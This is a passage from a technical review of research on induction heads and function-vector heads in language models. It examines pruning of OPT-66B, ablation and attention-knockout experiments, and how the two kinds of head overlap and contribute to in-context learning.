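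A second difficulty is that the capacity is a sum over all heads, so thousands of tiny scores can make up a large part of it. With the block lengths that Bansal and colleagues used, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the text would score about 0.009 on average by chance. Suppose 92 strong induction heads in OPT-66B scored 0.5 each and every other head scored 0.009. The strong heads would contribute 46 to the total and the others about 40, so nearly half of the capacity would come from heads that do no induction. The curve therefore can't show how many of the strong induction heads survive. Bansal and colleagues could easily have counted them, since they had both scores for every head.

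The most important heads were mostly in the middle layers. The heads with high prefix-matching scores were in layer 31 or later, and most of those with high copying scores were in layer 41 or later. Bansal and colleagues compared the heatmaps by eye and saw that the important heads and the induction heads overlapped, but some overlap would appear even if the two sets were related only by depth. The first 30 layers contain 47% of the model's heads but almost none of the strong prefix-matching heads. Deleting heads from the bottom layer upward would therefore keep most of the prefix-matching capacity until nearly half the heads were gone, without using any information about what each head does.

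The actual pruning did not follow this pattern, since important heads were concentrated in the middle layers and many heads in late layers must have been removed early. But layers could still differ in importance for reasons unrelated to induction, and this could explain part of the curve's shape. Comparing heads only with others in the same layer would remove this problem.

### Differences between tasks

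The link between importance and prefix matching varied by task. When Bansal and colleagues pruned heads using the importance rankings for HellaSwag and ReCoRD, prefix-matching capacity fell slowly at first. It fell faster with the OpenBookQA ranking, which means that more of the heads unimportant for that task had high prefix-matching scores. They concluded that some tasks rely on induction heads more than others.

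This makes sense for ReCoRD, where a long passage gives a head plenty of text to match. But they also noted that OPT-66B was more accurate on HellaSwag and ReCoRD than on OpenBookQA, which suggests a less interesting explanation. If a model is bad at a task, its loss on the correct answers may be a poor guide to which heads help, so the ranking will be noisier. Noise pulls the curve toward the straight line whether or not the task uses induction. Repeating the scoring on separate halves of each dataset would show how reliable each ranking is.

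### How many of the survivors could be induction heads

As in the invented model with 100 heads, the overlap depends on the cutoff for counting a head as an induction head, and Bansal and colleagues don't give one. If the 2% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores count as induction heads, there are 92 of them. If all 92 survived pruning, they would make up 6.7% of the 1,382 surviving heads.

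In general, if a fraction $f$ of all heads are induction heads and a fraction $1-p$ survive, induction heads can be at most $f/(1-p)$ of the survivors. At 70% pruning this gives:

| Share of all heads that count as induction heads | Number of heads | Largest possible share of the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92 | 7% |
| 5% | 230 | 17% |
| 10% | 461 | 33% |
| 15% | 691 | 50% |

Induction heads could make up half of the survivors only if at least 15% of the model's heads both counted as induction heads and survived pruning. This conflicts with the finding that only a small subset of heads had high prefix-matching scores. Counting function-vector heads too, with the same 2% cutoff, raises the maximum share of survivors to only 13%, as calculated earlier for the invented model.

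Induction heads could still survive pruning at a much higher rate than other heads. If pruning were unrelated to induction, about 28 of the 92 induction heads would survive. If 80 survived, that would be striking evidence that OPT-66B depends on them, though they would still make up 6% of the surviving heads.

Bansal and colleagues don't report such a count. They also didn't remove the induction heads to measure the effect on accuracy, so they have no direct evidence that these heads contribute to the tasks. They conclude, more modestly than some summaries suggest, that induction heads overlap with important heads "to varying degrees" and are not the only heads capable of sophisticated in-context learning. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) also describes the result as "some degree of overlap", and reports this kind of removal experiment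 in other models.

The paper also argues that induction heads must be capable of more than simple copying, because the tasks are more complex than repeating random text. The overlap alone doesn't support this, because a head could be important for a complex task by doing simple copying that another component needs.

### Idle heads as a rival explanation

Pruning may mainly separate active heads from idle ones. A head's attention weights must sum to one at every position, even when no token is relevant. In many models, the attention then goes to the first token of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. The head usually passes on very little from that token, so its output is close to zero.

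An idle head would score low on both measurements that Bansal and colleagues compared. The importance score multiplies a head's output by the gradient, so a tiny output usually gives a tiny score. The head's attention to the first token adds nothing to its prefix-matching score, because the first token can't follow an earlier copy of the current token. Pruning would therefore remove idle heads first, and prefix-matching capacity would stay high during their removal, even if induction heads were no more important than other active heads.

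The table compares three hypothetical cases. In the second, 40% of the heads are idle, and among the rest, importance is unrelated to prefix matching. In the third, all prefix-matching capacity is spread evenly over the most important 30% of heads.

| Heads removed | Importance and prefix matching unrelated | 40% of heads idle | All capacity in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
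| 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 17% | 33% |

The curve for OPT-66B, which became steep after 40%, looks more like the idle-head case than the last case. A moderate link between induction and importance could produce a similar curve, so this doesn't prove the idle-head explanation. But the resemblance does make a curve well above the straight line weak evidence that induction itself is what matters.

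Heads fixed on the first token are common in some models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) classifies 54% to 78% of heads this way in three models with about a billion active parameters, and finds only three or four heads that carry induction in each of the two models for which it lists them. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) showed that heads fixed on the first token are often expendable. When they pruned the heads with the most attention on the first token at a pruning ratio of 25%, average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 69.4% in Gemma-3-12B and from 67.3% to 63.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test models above 12 billion parameters or models with OPT's type of attention, and they recommend the method only for low to moderate pruning.

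Other evidence suggests that not all the heads OPT-66B could lose were idle. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 12 ways of identifying idle heads in 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Using the best method for each model, they could switch off about 12% of the heads on average, and at most 21%, while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, within one percentage point. That limit is stricter than "little change", and smaller models may have fewer heads to spare, but 12% is still far below the 70% of heads that OPT-66B could lose.

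In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters twice on each input, first recording which heads had large outputs and then using only those heads. They could silence up to 80% of the heads on average with similar performance. Most of OPT-66B's heads therefore seem to contribute little on any given input.

Liu and colleagues stress that this differs from pruning, because different inputs use different heads. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head that is idle on Wikipedia text, where it attends mostly to the first token, but active on computer code. Removing it hurt performance on code and made almost no difference on Wikipedia. Induction heads may often behave like this too, since they have nothing to match when a text doesn't repeat itself. Whether a head is idle therefore depends partly on the prompts. A ranking averaged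 over 14 language tasks will favor heads that are active on many of those prompts, so pruning by it could remove a head that is vital for something else.

A fairly simple control could distinguish the two explanations. A researcher would match each strong induction head in OPT-66B with other heads in the same layer that have similar average output sizes on the task prompts but low prefix-matching scores. If the induction heads survived 70% pruning more often than their matches, induction would explain part of their survival. If both groups survived equally often, pruning would be selecting for activity in general. Matching on output size is better than matching on attention to the first token because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that output size identified idle heads more reliably. Liu and colleagues also found that the OPT heads with small outputs tend to spread their attention evenly,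 so a first-token test would miss them.

Matching heads on output size would be a conservative control. An induction head may be important because it writes a lot to the residual stream, and matching would remove that advantage from the comparison.

### Evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between pruning and induction scores on a newer model with more than 20 billion parameters. In the closest work, *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) set the outputs of the top 10% of "induction heads" in Llama2-70B to zero. This lowered average accuracy on classification tasks with eight examples from 80.6% to 2.5%, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it only to 79.1%.

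This effect is very large, but it bears on a different question. Yang and colleagues chose heads by how much each attended to the answers in the example prompts, not by prefix matching on random text, and then showed that the model needs those heads to give such answers. They also didn't rank all the heads by importance, so their result doesn't show which other heads the model needs.

Overlap has been counted directly in smaller models, but not in OPT-66B. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) identified induction heads in four models using repeated random text. They separately identified the heads that mattered for six datasets by estimating how the output would change if they masked the key words in the input. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number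 in either, ranged from 0% to 16.7%.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. For the dataset with the highest overlap in each model, the table lists the number of shared heads, calculated from the reported percentage, next to the number expected if the two sets were unrelated.

| Model and dataset | All heads | Induction heads | Important heads | Shared | Expected by chance |
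|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, question answering | 144 | 24 | 109 | 19 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, question answering | 512 | 62 | 162 | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, translation | 336 | 33 | 116 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B, question answering | 1,024 | 61 | 227 | 12 | 14 |

In GPT-2 Small, 19 of the 24 induction heads were important, but so were three quarters of all the model's heads. Even in these most favorable cases, induction heads were no more likely to be important than other heads.

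This finding doesn't refute the result for OPT-66B. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the task, so the models relied much less on learning it from the prompt, and they were far smaller. But the finding shows that a link between induction and importance can't be assumed, and that even a 79% overlap can be close to chance.

The overlap may also depend on the type of attention. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares induction scores in two families of models. In Pythia, which uses ordinary multi-head attention like OPT, high-scoring heads were scattered over many layers, and their number grew with model size. In Qwen2.5, where groups of heads share keys and values, fewer heads had high scores, and they were concentrated in certain layers. Many newer models also share keys and values this way, so the number of induction heads and their share of the heads that survive pruning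 could be quite different from those in OPT-66B.

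## What happens when high-scoring induction heads are removed

In OPT-66B, heads with high prefix-matching scores survive pruning more often than others, but that is only a correlation. A direct test is to switch off the highest-scoring heads and see which tasks the model can no longer do. Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova ran this test on the open models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*.

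### Removing the top 1% and 3% of heads

Crosbie and Shutova scored every head by prefix matching alone, using a sequence of 50 random tokens written four times. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98. They then removed the top 1% or 3% of heads, which is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B and about 23 or 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B.

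The experiment used mean ablation, with averages taken over 500 long samples of ordinary English. A control run instead removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from each layer. Matching by layer avoids a weakness of the OPT-66B comparison, where important heads and induction heads could overlap just because both are common at certain depths.

The main tasks were artificial, so that the model would have to learn them from the prompt. In the Repetition task, the model labels a sequence of letters "Foo" if they alternate and "Bar" if they are random. The prompt gives examples such as "P L P L: Foo" and "D Y P A: Bar", then a new sequence to label, such as "J E J E". In another task, the model labels pairs of words, such as a fruit and an animal ("Foo") or a piece of furniture and a profession ("Bar"). A harder version has four kinds of pair and four labels. The table shows accuracy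 in percent, with ten examples in the prompt for two labels and twenty for four.

| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repetition, InternLM | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels, Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels, InternLM | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
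| Word pairs, four labels, Llama | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| Word pairs, four labels, InternLM | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing gives 50% on Repetition, so the intact Llama model was 41.3 points above chance. Removing about ten high-scoring induction heads lowered accuracy by 31.6 points, roughly three quarters of that margin, while removing ten random heads lowered it by 5.4 points. This is strong evidence that the task depends heavily on a very small group of heads.

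The effect was weaker in InternLM, which lost 14.7 of its 38.1 points above chance. Removing another 46 heads made almost no further difference on Repetition, but it greatly reduced performance with four labels. The larger model may have more ways of doing the simpler task, but this is a guess because the two models differ in more than size.

Zero ablation gave nearly the same result for the induction heads (59.5% instead of 59.7% for Llama on Repetition), but not for the random heads. Removing a random 3% of heads left Llama at 91.2%, compared with 79.7% in the main experiment. In the zero-ablation runs, Crosbie and Shutova drew the random heads from any layer except the last. The type of ablation could explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that the layers with many induction heads contain other important heads. If so, a control drawn from all layers would exaggerate the special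 role of induction.

### What the drop in accuracy hides

An accuracy of about 50% can mean that a model is guessing or that it always gives the same answer. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* distinguishes the two, using rebuilt versions of the same tasks and a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. When the model was given ten examples and its top 31 heads were removed, its accuracy fell by 75 to 77 percentage points on patterned letter sequences and rose by 15 to 38 points on random ones. The model therefore mostly failed to label patterned sequences as patterned, rather than guessing.

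This raises a problem for the letter tasks. In "J E J E", the second J follows an earlier J, so an induction head can respond to the repetition within the sequence. Removing induction heads might stop the model from noticing that the letters repeat, even if it could still learn from the examples what "Foo" means. The word pairs are a cleaner test because "grape shark" contains no repetition. Crosbie and Shutova also ensured that the two-label prompts never paired the query's first word with another word of the same kind, so the model couldn't succeed by finding "grape" and copying its label. On this task, removing 1% of Llama's heads lowered the score by only about 3 points with ten examples, but by 11 points with five. Removing 3% lowered it by 30 points or more in both cases.

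### Ordinary language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven existing datasets. For each, they calculated the benefit from examples as the model's accuracy with ten examples minus its accuracy with none. This helps to distinguish in-context learning from the model's general ability. The table gives the benefit for Llama-3-8B in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies they report. It omits WSC, where examples did not help the intact model.

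| Dataset | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (is the text subjective?) | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| ETHOS (is it hate speech?) | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 |

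The result for SUBJ is convincing, and InternLM showed a similar fall on it, from 20.3 points to 11.9. Results on the other tasks are more mixed. Crosbie and Shutova report the changes as percentages, so a loss of only 2.5 points on SST-2 appears as 113%. They say in their summary that removing the heads brings performance with examples close to performance without examples. With the top 1% removed, however, the benefit of examples disappeared only on SST-2, where it was already small. On RTE about two thirds of it remained, and on ETHOS the examples helped as much as before.

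The most informative comparison replaces the usual labels with "Foo" and "Bar". On SST-2 with the labels "Positive" and "Negative", removing ten high-scoring induction heads lowered Llama's accuracy only from 94.6% to 92.5%. With "Foo" and "Bar", accuracy fell from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads left it at 93.0%. The model can judge a review without these heads, but it seems to need them to learn from the prompt which arbitrary label goes with which judgment. InternLM again depended on them less consistently. With the arbitrary labels, it lost less than one point on SST-2 but 18 points on RTE.

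Some of the removed heads may also have been function-vector heads, which could account for part of these losses.

### Blocking only the induction pattern

Removing a head stops everything it does, so ablation cannot show whether a head with a high prefix-matching score matters because of prefix matching or for some unrelated reason. Crosbie and Shutova therefore used attention knockout, which leaves the head in place but stops it from attending to chosen positions. They set the head's raw attention scores at those positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights there zero. The head then divides its attention among the remaining positions.

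They blocked each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed an earlier token of the same kind. At a fruit, for example, the head could not attend to the words that had followed earlier fruits. At the final colon, it could not attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. For the letter tasks, they applied the rule only to labels, colons and line breaks. The table shows accuracy on Repetition with ten examples.

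| Model and share of heads | Intact | Pattern blocked | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1% | 91.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama, 3% | 91.3 | 58.7 | 51.5 |
| InternLM, 1% | 88.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| InternLM, 3% | 88.1 | 61.2 | 72.5 |

In most cases, blocking the heads' induction attention pattern reduced performance about as much as removing the heads. This is good evidence that the heads matter mainly because of that pattern.

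In InternLM, blocking the pattern in 3% of the heads clearly did more damage than removing those heads. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that these heads depend on their usual pattern. Interference is another likely reason. A blocked head still has to attend somewhere, so it writes information from the wrong positions into the residual stream, whereas mean ablation writes something fairly neutral. Blocking an equal number of unrelated positions in the same heads would show how much of the damage comes from this interference, but Crosbie and Shutova did not include this control.

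The knockout also hides every earlier label from the final colon, including the wrong ones, so it shows that the heads need to see the labels but not how they find the right one. A basic induction head at the final colon would match all the earlier colons and attend to "Foo" and "Bar" alike. In one example Crosbie and Shutova inspected, Llama's highest-scoring head attended mostly to "Foo", the correct answer. At the word "grape", the same head attended to words that had followed other fruits. They describe this as a "fuzzy" form of prefix matching, which works on categories as well as exact tokens. They examined only a few heads this way, and the behavior was not universal.

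They acknowledge that they identified induction heads only by prefix matching and did not trace the circuits behind them. They also leave open the effect of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and the effect of a knockout on ordinary language tasks. Finally, they note that removing one mechanism cannot rule out contributions from others.

### How induction heads choose between matches

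Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, studied how a head chooses when a token has had several different successors. They built texts from random tokens arranged in a few fixed orders. If a text mixes the blocks "b c a" and "c b a", for example, the token after "c" is "a" in one block and "b" in the other, so a model must work out which block it is in. The main version used four orderings of the same eight tokens and repeated each ordering eight times, with the blocks shuffled. A harder version also arranged the blocks into larger repeating groups.

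Setting the outputs of all identified induction heads to zero reduced the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models to chance performance. The 3B model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The test texts consist entirely of repetition, so heavy dependence on induction heads is expected. The 3B model's remaining ability is more surprising. It means either that the model had another way to predict the sequence or that the scoring missed some of its induction heads.

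Induction heads in earlier layers attended to every previous successor of the current token, but some in later layers learned, as the text went on, to attend to the successors from the right kind of block. To find where the information about the kind of block came from, Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each head's output to tell whether the current block was of the same kind as the previous one. They called the heads that allowed this "context-matching heads" and found that many models need them for the task. When they removed all the heads with a classification accuracy above 85%, the models predicted much less accurately, and the induction heads attended to the right successors less often.

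Removing a single context-matching head from the 1.5B model also affected an induction head in the next layer. The removed head, in layer 13, always attended to the previous token, like the previous-token heads that make induction possible. Without it, the induction head still attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the correct block.

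In the usual prefix-matching test, each token always has the same successor, so the test doesn't require choosing between possible successors. An induction head that had lost its context-matching heads to pruning would probably still score high, even though it had become much less useful. Counting the induction heads that survive pruning could therefore overestimate how much of their function survives.

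### Recalling a list in order

Bajaj and colleagues tested memory for order in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word near the middle of the list and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores reduced this probability in most models that had shown a clear preference for that word. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the probability was 1.4% after this removal, compared with 6.9% after removing 100 random heads. Even with no heads removed, the probability was at most about 7% in any base model. Llama had almost no preference for the next word to begin with, so removing heads could not reduce it much.

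A second experiment used a task that the models could do. The prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters. Each of the first nine was followed by a copy, and the model had to reproduce the tenth. The experiment measured how often the model followed one letter with the next one on the list. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, this rate was 0.98. It fell to 0.28 without the top 50 induction heads, about 5% of all the model's heads, but only to 0.90 without 50 random heads. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 0.97 with all heads, 0.00 without the top induction heads and 1.00 without the random heads.

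These differences are large, but the comparison is uninformative when more heads are removed. Removing 100 random heads reduced Llama's figure to 0.21 and Qwen's to 0.00, so removing that many largely destroys the ability whichever heads are chosen. In the base version of Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing the top 25 induction heads (0.46 compared with 0.54). Mistral and Gemma could not learn the task reliably even when intact.

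Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.34 in base Llama-3.1-8B, with most heads scoring about the same. But Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher. These results are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the different test texts, so the heads that Bajaj and colleagues removed may not all have been the strongest induction heads.

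### Whether higher scores mean greater dependence

If high induction scores showed how much a model depends on induction, training a model to have stronger induction heads should make removing them more harmful. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* by training models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They trained some only on ordinary text and others also on short snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. The snippets became less frequent as training went on. Training used the same amount of computation for all models of a given size.

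Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction head in each layer, or 4% to 8% of all heads. They describe these as the top 2% in each layer, but the models had at most 24 heads per layer, so 2% would be less than one head. They tested the models on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, with ten examples each. The table shows the relative change in average accuracy.

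| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With repeated snippets: induction heads removed | With repeated snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the model trained on ordinary text more than the model trained with added snippets. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can be easy to detect without being necessary. They suggest that the snippets created spare induction heads that could stand in for one another.

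The general point is sensible, but these results support it only weakly. Removing random heads produced a 17% improvement, which suggests a lot of noise. At 0.5B, subtracting the effect of random removal also reverses the conclusion, because the induction heads then account for a loss of about 10 percentage points in the model trained on ordinary text and 14 in the one trained with repeated snippets. At 1B, the model trained on ordinary text had 12 heads with positive induction scores and the other had 6, so at that size greater dependence went together with more induction activity.

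*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* provides better evidence. It compares three models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on the same text, including one with an ordinary design and a "looped" model that ran some of its layers twice. Their strongest induction heads had similar scores at the end of training. But removing a large share of the induction heads, while sparing the top function-vector heads, hurt the looped model more, both on tasks with examples and in the token-loss difference.

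*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also finds no firm link between the score of a model's top head and how much the model gains from context. Across eight small open models, the top heads scored between 0.87 and 0.98, and the correlation between score and gain was 0.57, which is not statistically significant with only eight models. A high score is therefore a reasonable way to choose heads for an ablation experiment, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

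### Which tasks and model sizes the evidence covers

The clearest losses occur when the answer is in the prompt and the model has to find it there. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) calls these tasks extractive, and calls tasks abstractive when the model has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt. Completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo" is abstractive. Reproducing a list is purely extractive. Choosing between "Foo" and "Bar" is also extractive in a sense, since both labels appear in the examples. Induction heads matter much less for classification when the labels are ordinary words and the model already understands the task. There is little evidence on how removing these heads affects abstractive tasks. Sabry and Belz tested some, but they report only modest losses, in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

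The dependence extends to speech. In SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text, half of the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech were also in the top 50 for text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the top heads for either speech or text substantially reduced in-context learning, while removing random heads had only a small effect.

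InternLM2-20B is the largest model in these experiments whose heads were chosen by prefix matching. Yang and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but chose heads by their attention to the answers in the examples. Removing those heads from Llama3-70B lowered average accuracy from 81.1% to 0.9%, while removing random heads lowered it to 77.9%. Guessing among the labels would score far above 0.9%, so the damaged model must have almost entirely stopped producing valid labels. Crosbie and Shutova's scoring could not show this failure, because it always counted the most probable label as the model's answer.

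No comparable removal experiment exists for OPT-66B. Based on the results from smaller models, OPT-66B probably also needs some of its induction heads to learn arbitrary labels or copy from the prompt. But removing 1% of heads reduced Repetition performance much less in the 20B model than in the 8B one, so the size of the effect in OPT-66B is hard to predict.

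## Function-vector heads compared with induction heads

Some of the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* may have been function-vector (FV) heads as well as induction heads. Separating the two roles requires an FV score that doesn't depend on attention to repeated tokens.

### How the FV score works

Eric Todd and colleagues introduced such a score in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Their prompts contain ten solved examples of a task and then a new question. A shorter prompt for antonyms would be "hot: cold, big: small, early:", where the correct answer is "late". They score each head on each task as follows:

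1. Run the model on correct prompts and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, as in "hot: small, big: cold, early:", so that the examples no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt and record the probability of the correct answer, "late".
4. Run it again, but replace the head's output at the last token with the average from step 1. Record the probability again.

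The FV score is the average gain in probability over many shuffled prompts and tasks:

$$\text{FV score}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\tilde{p}}\Big[\, f\big(\tilde{p} \mid a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}\big)[y] \;-\; f(\tilde{p})[y] \,\Big]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt for task $t$, $y$ is the correct answer, and $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$. The term $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on correct prompts for the task. The table shows the calculation for one head, with invented numbers and only two tasks.

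| Task | Probability on shuffled prompts | Probability with the head's average output inserted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Past tense | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

This head's FV score is (0.08 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.05, which would be very high in practice. The best head in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored about 0.053, and the best in Llama 2 70B scored about 0.037. No single head restores the task.

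The averaging in step 1 keeps mainly what the correct prompts for a task have in common, because their examples and questions differ. If a head only copies a particular word from each prompt, its average output would mix many unrelated words, and inserting that average should do little to help the model produce "late".

Prefix matching measures where a head attends, while the FV score measures the head's effect on the answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that this effect is negative for some heads that respond to the example answers, meaning they make the correct prediction less likely.

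### What the top heads carry

Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the top-scoring heads for a task and called the result a function vector. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the model's layers. On six simple tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

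A function vector evidently contains more information about its task than a list of likely answers. The vector for naming capitals does raise the probability of answers such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Todd and colleagues tested whether this effect alone could explain the vectors' performance by building new vectors that promoted the same 100 words to the same degree. The new vectors were much less accurate, scoring 4.8% on antonyms compared with 48.2% for the originals, and 58.1% on capitals compared with 83.2%.

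The function vector also can't do the task alone. The same antonym vector makes the model answer "small" for "big" and "big" for "small". If adding a fixed vector $v$ directly turned each word into the other, adding it twice would return the original word, so $v + v = 0$ and $v$ would be zero. Later parts of the model must therefore do the conversion. Consistent with this, adding the vector in the last layers has almost no effect.

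The number of heads used for the vector depended on the size of the model:

| Model | All heads | Heads in the function vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

Todd and colleagues chose the figure of 100 heads for the largest model, so it doesn't show that the model has 100 FV heads. They varied the number only in GPT-J, where the benefit leveled off at around ten heads for most tasks, and increased it roughly in proportion to the total number of heads for the larger models.

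### Why attention to the examples can't separate the two kinds

On prompts with examples, the top ten function-vector heads in GPT-J attended mostly to the examples' answers. An induction head would do much the same, because it matches the final colon to the earlier ones and attends to the tokens after them.

The heads are easier to tell apart on repeated random text, where three of the ten also had high prefix-matching scores (0.56, 0.49 and 0.31). Several of the others attended to the answers in real prompts but did not match prefixes on random tokens.

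Yang and colleagues removed "induction heads" from 70-billion-parameter models, choosing them by their attention to the answers in the examples. That criterion probably selects many FV heads too, so the experiment is weak evidence about which kind the models needed.

The FV score identifies only the heads that respond to one kind of prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the method to written instructions and finds that the heads involved are partly different. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a task in which the model must add one to the usual answer of a sum. None of the FV heads found by the usual method are among the heads that pass on the "+1" rule. A head with a low FV score may therefore still carry information about tasks.

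### How much the two sets overlap

Yin and Steinhardt measured induction and function-vector (FV) scores for the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were versions of GPT-2, and one was Llama 2 7B. They based the induction score only on attention over 50 random tokens written twice, and did not test copying. They counted the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and FV heads, respectively.

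In seven models, no head was both an FV head and an induction head. In the other five, 5% to 15% of the induction heads were also FV heads. But FV scores and induction scores were clearly related. In most models, the typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the FV score.

These findings are compatible because a head can score high and still fall outside the top 2%. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, while a head at the 90th to 95th percentile ranks roughly between 51st and 102nd.

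The seven models without overlap are weaker evidence than they seem, because four of them have fewer than 150 heads and therefore only one to three heads in each set. With sets that small, a single shared head would have produced an overlap of at least a third, and none of the 12 models had an overlap that large. Five of the eight larger models had some overlap, of one to three heads. That is a small number, but chance alone would produce an average of only 0.4 shared heads in a model with 1,024 heads.

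Induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, and FV heads tended to be deeper. This also suggests that they are different kinds of head, although the gap in depth was small.

### Ablation with exclusion

Because the scores are correlated, removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some heads with high FV scores. Yin and Steinhardt first ignored this overlap and used mean ablation to remove the top 1% to 20% of heads by each score. They measured few-shot accuracy, with ten examples per prompt, on 19 tasks that had not been used to compute the FV scores.

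Removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads. As more heads were removed, the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads became more similar, but the two sets of removed heads also overlapped more.

They then repeated the experiment using ablation with exclusion. When removing induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% by FV score, and when removing FV heads, they spared any head in the top 2% by induction score. Suppose a researcher wants to remove 5% of the heads in a model with 1,024, which is 51 heads. If three of the 51 heads with the highest induction scores are also top FV heads, the researcher keeps those three and removes the heads ranked 52nd to 54th instead, so the total is still 51.

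With this control, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy by about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced it substantially. The gap between the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads was wider in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the effects were similar even without exclusion.

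This is the best available evidence that few-shot learning in ordinary models of this size depends more on FV heads than on induction heads, but there are a few reasons to interpret it carefully.

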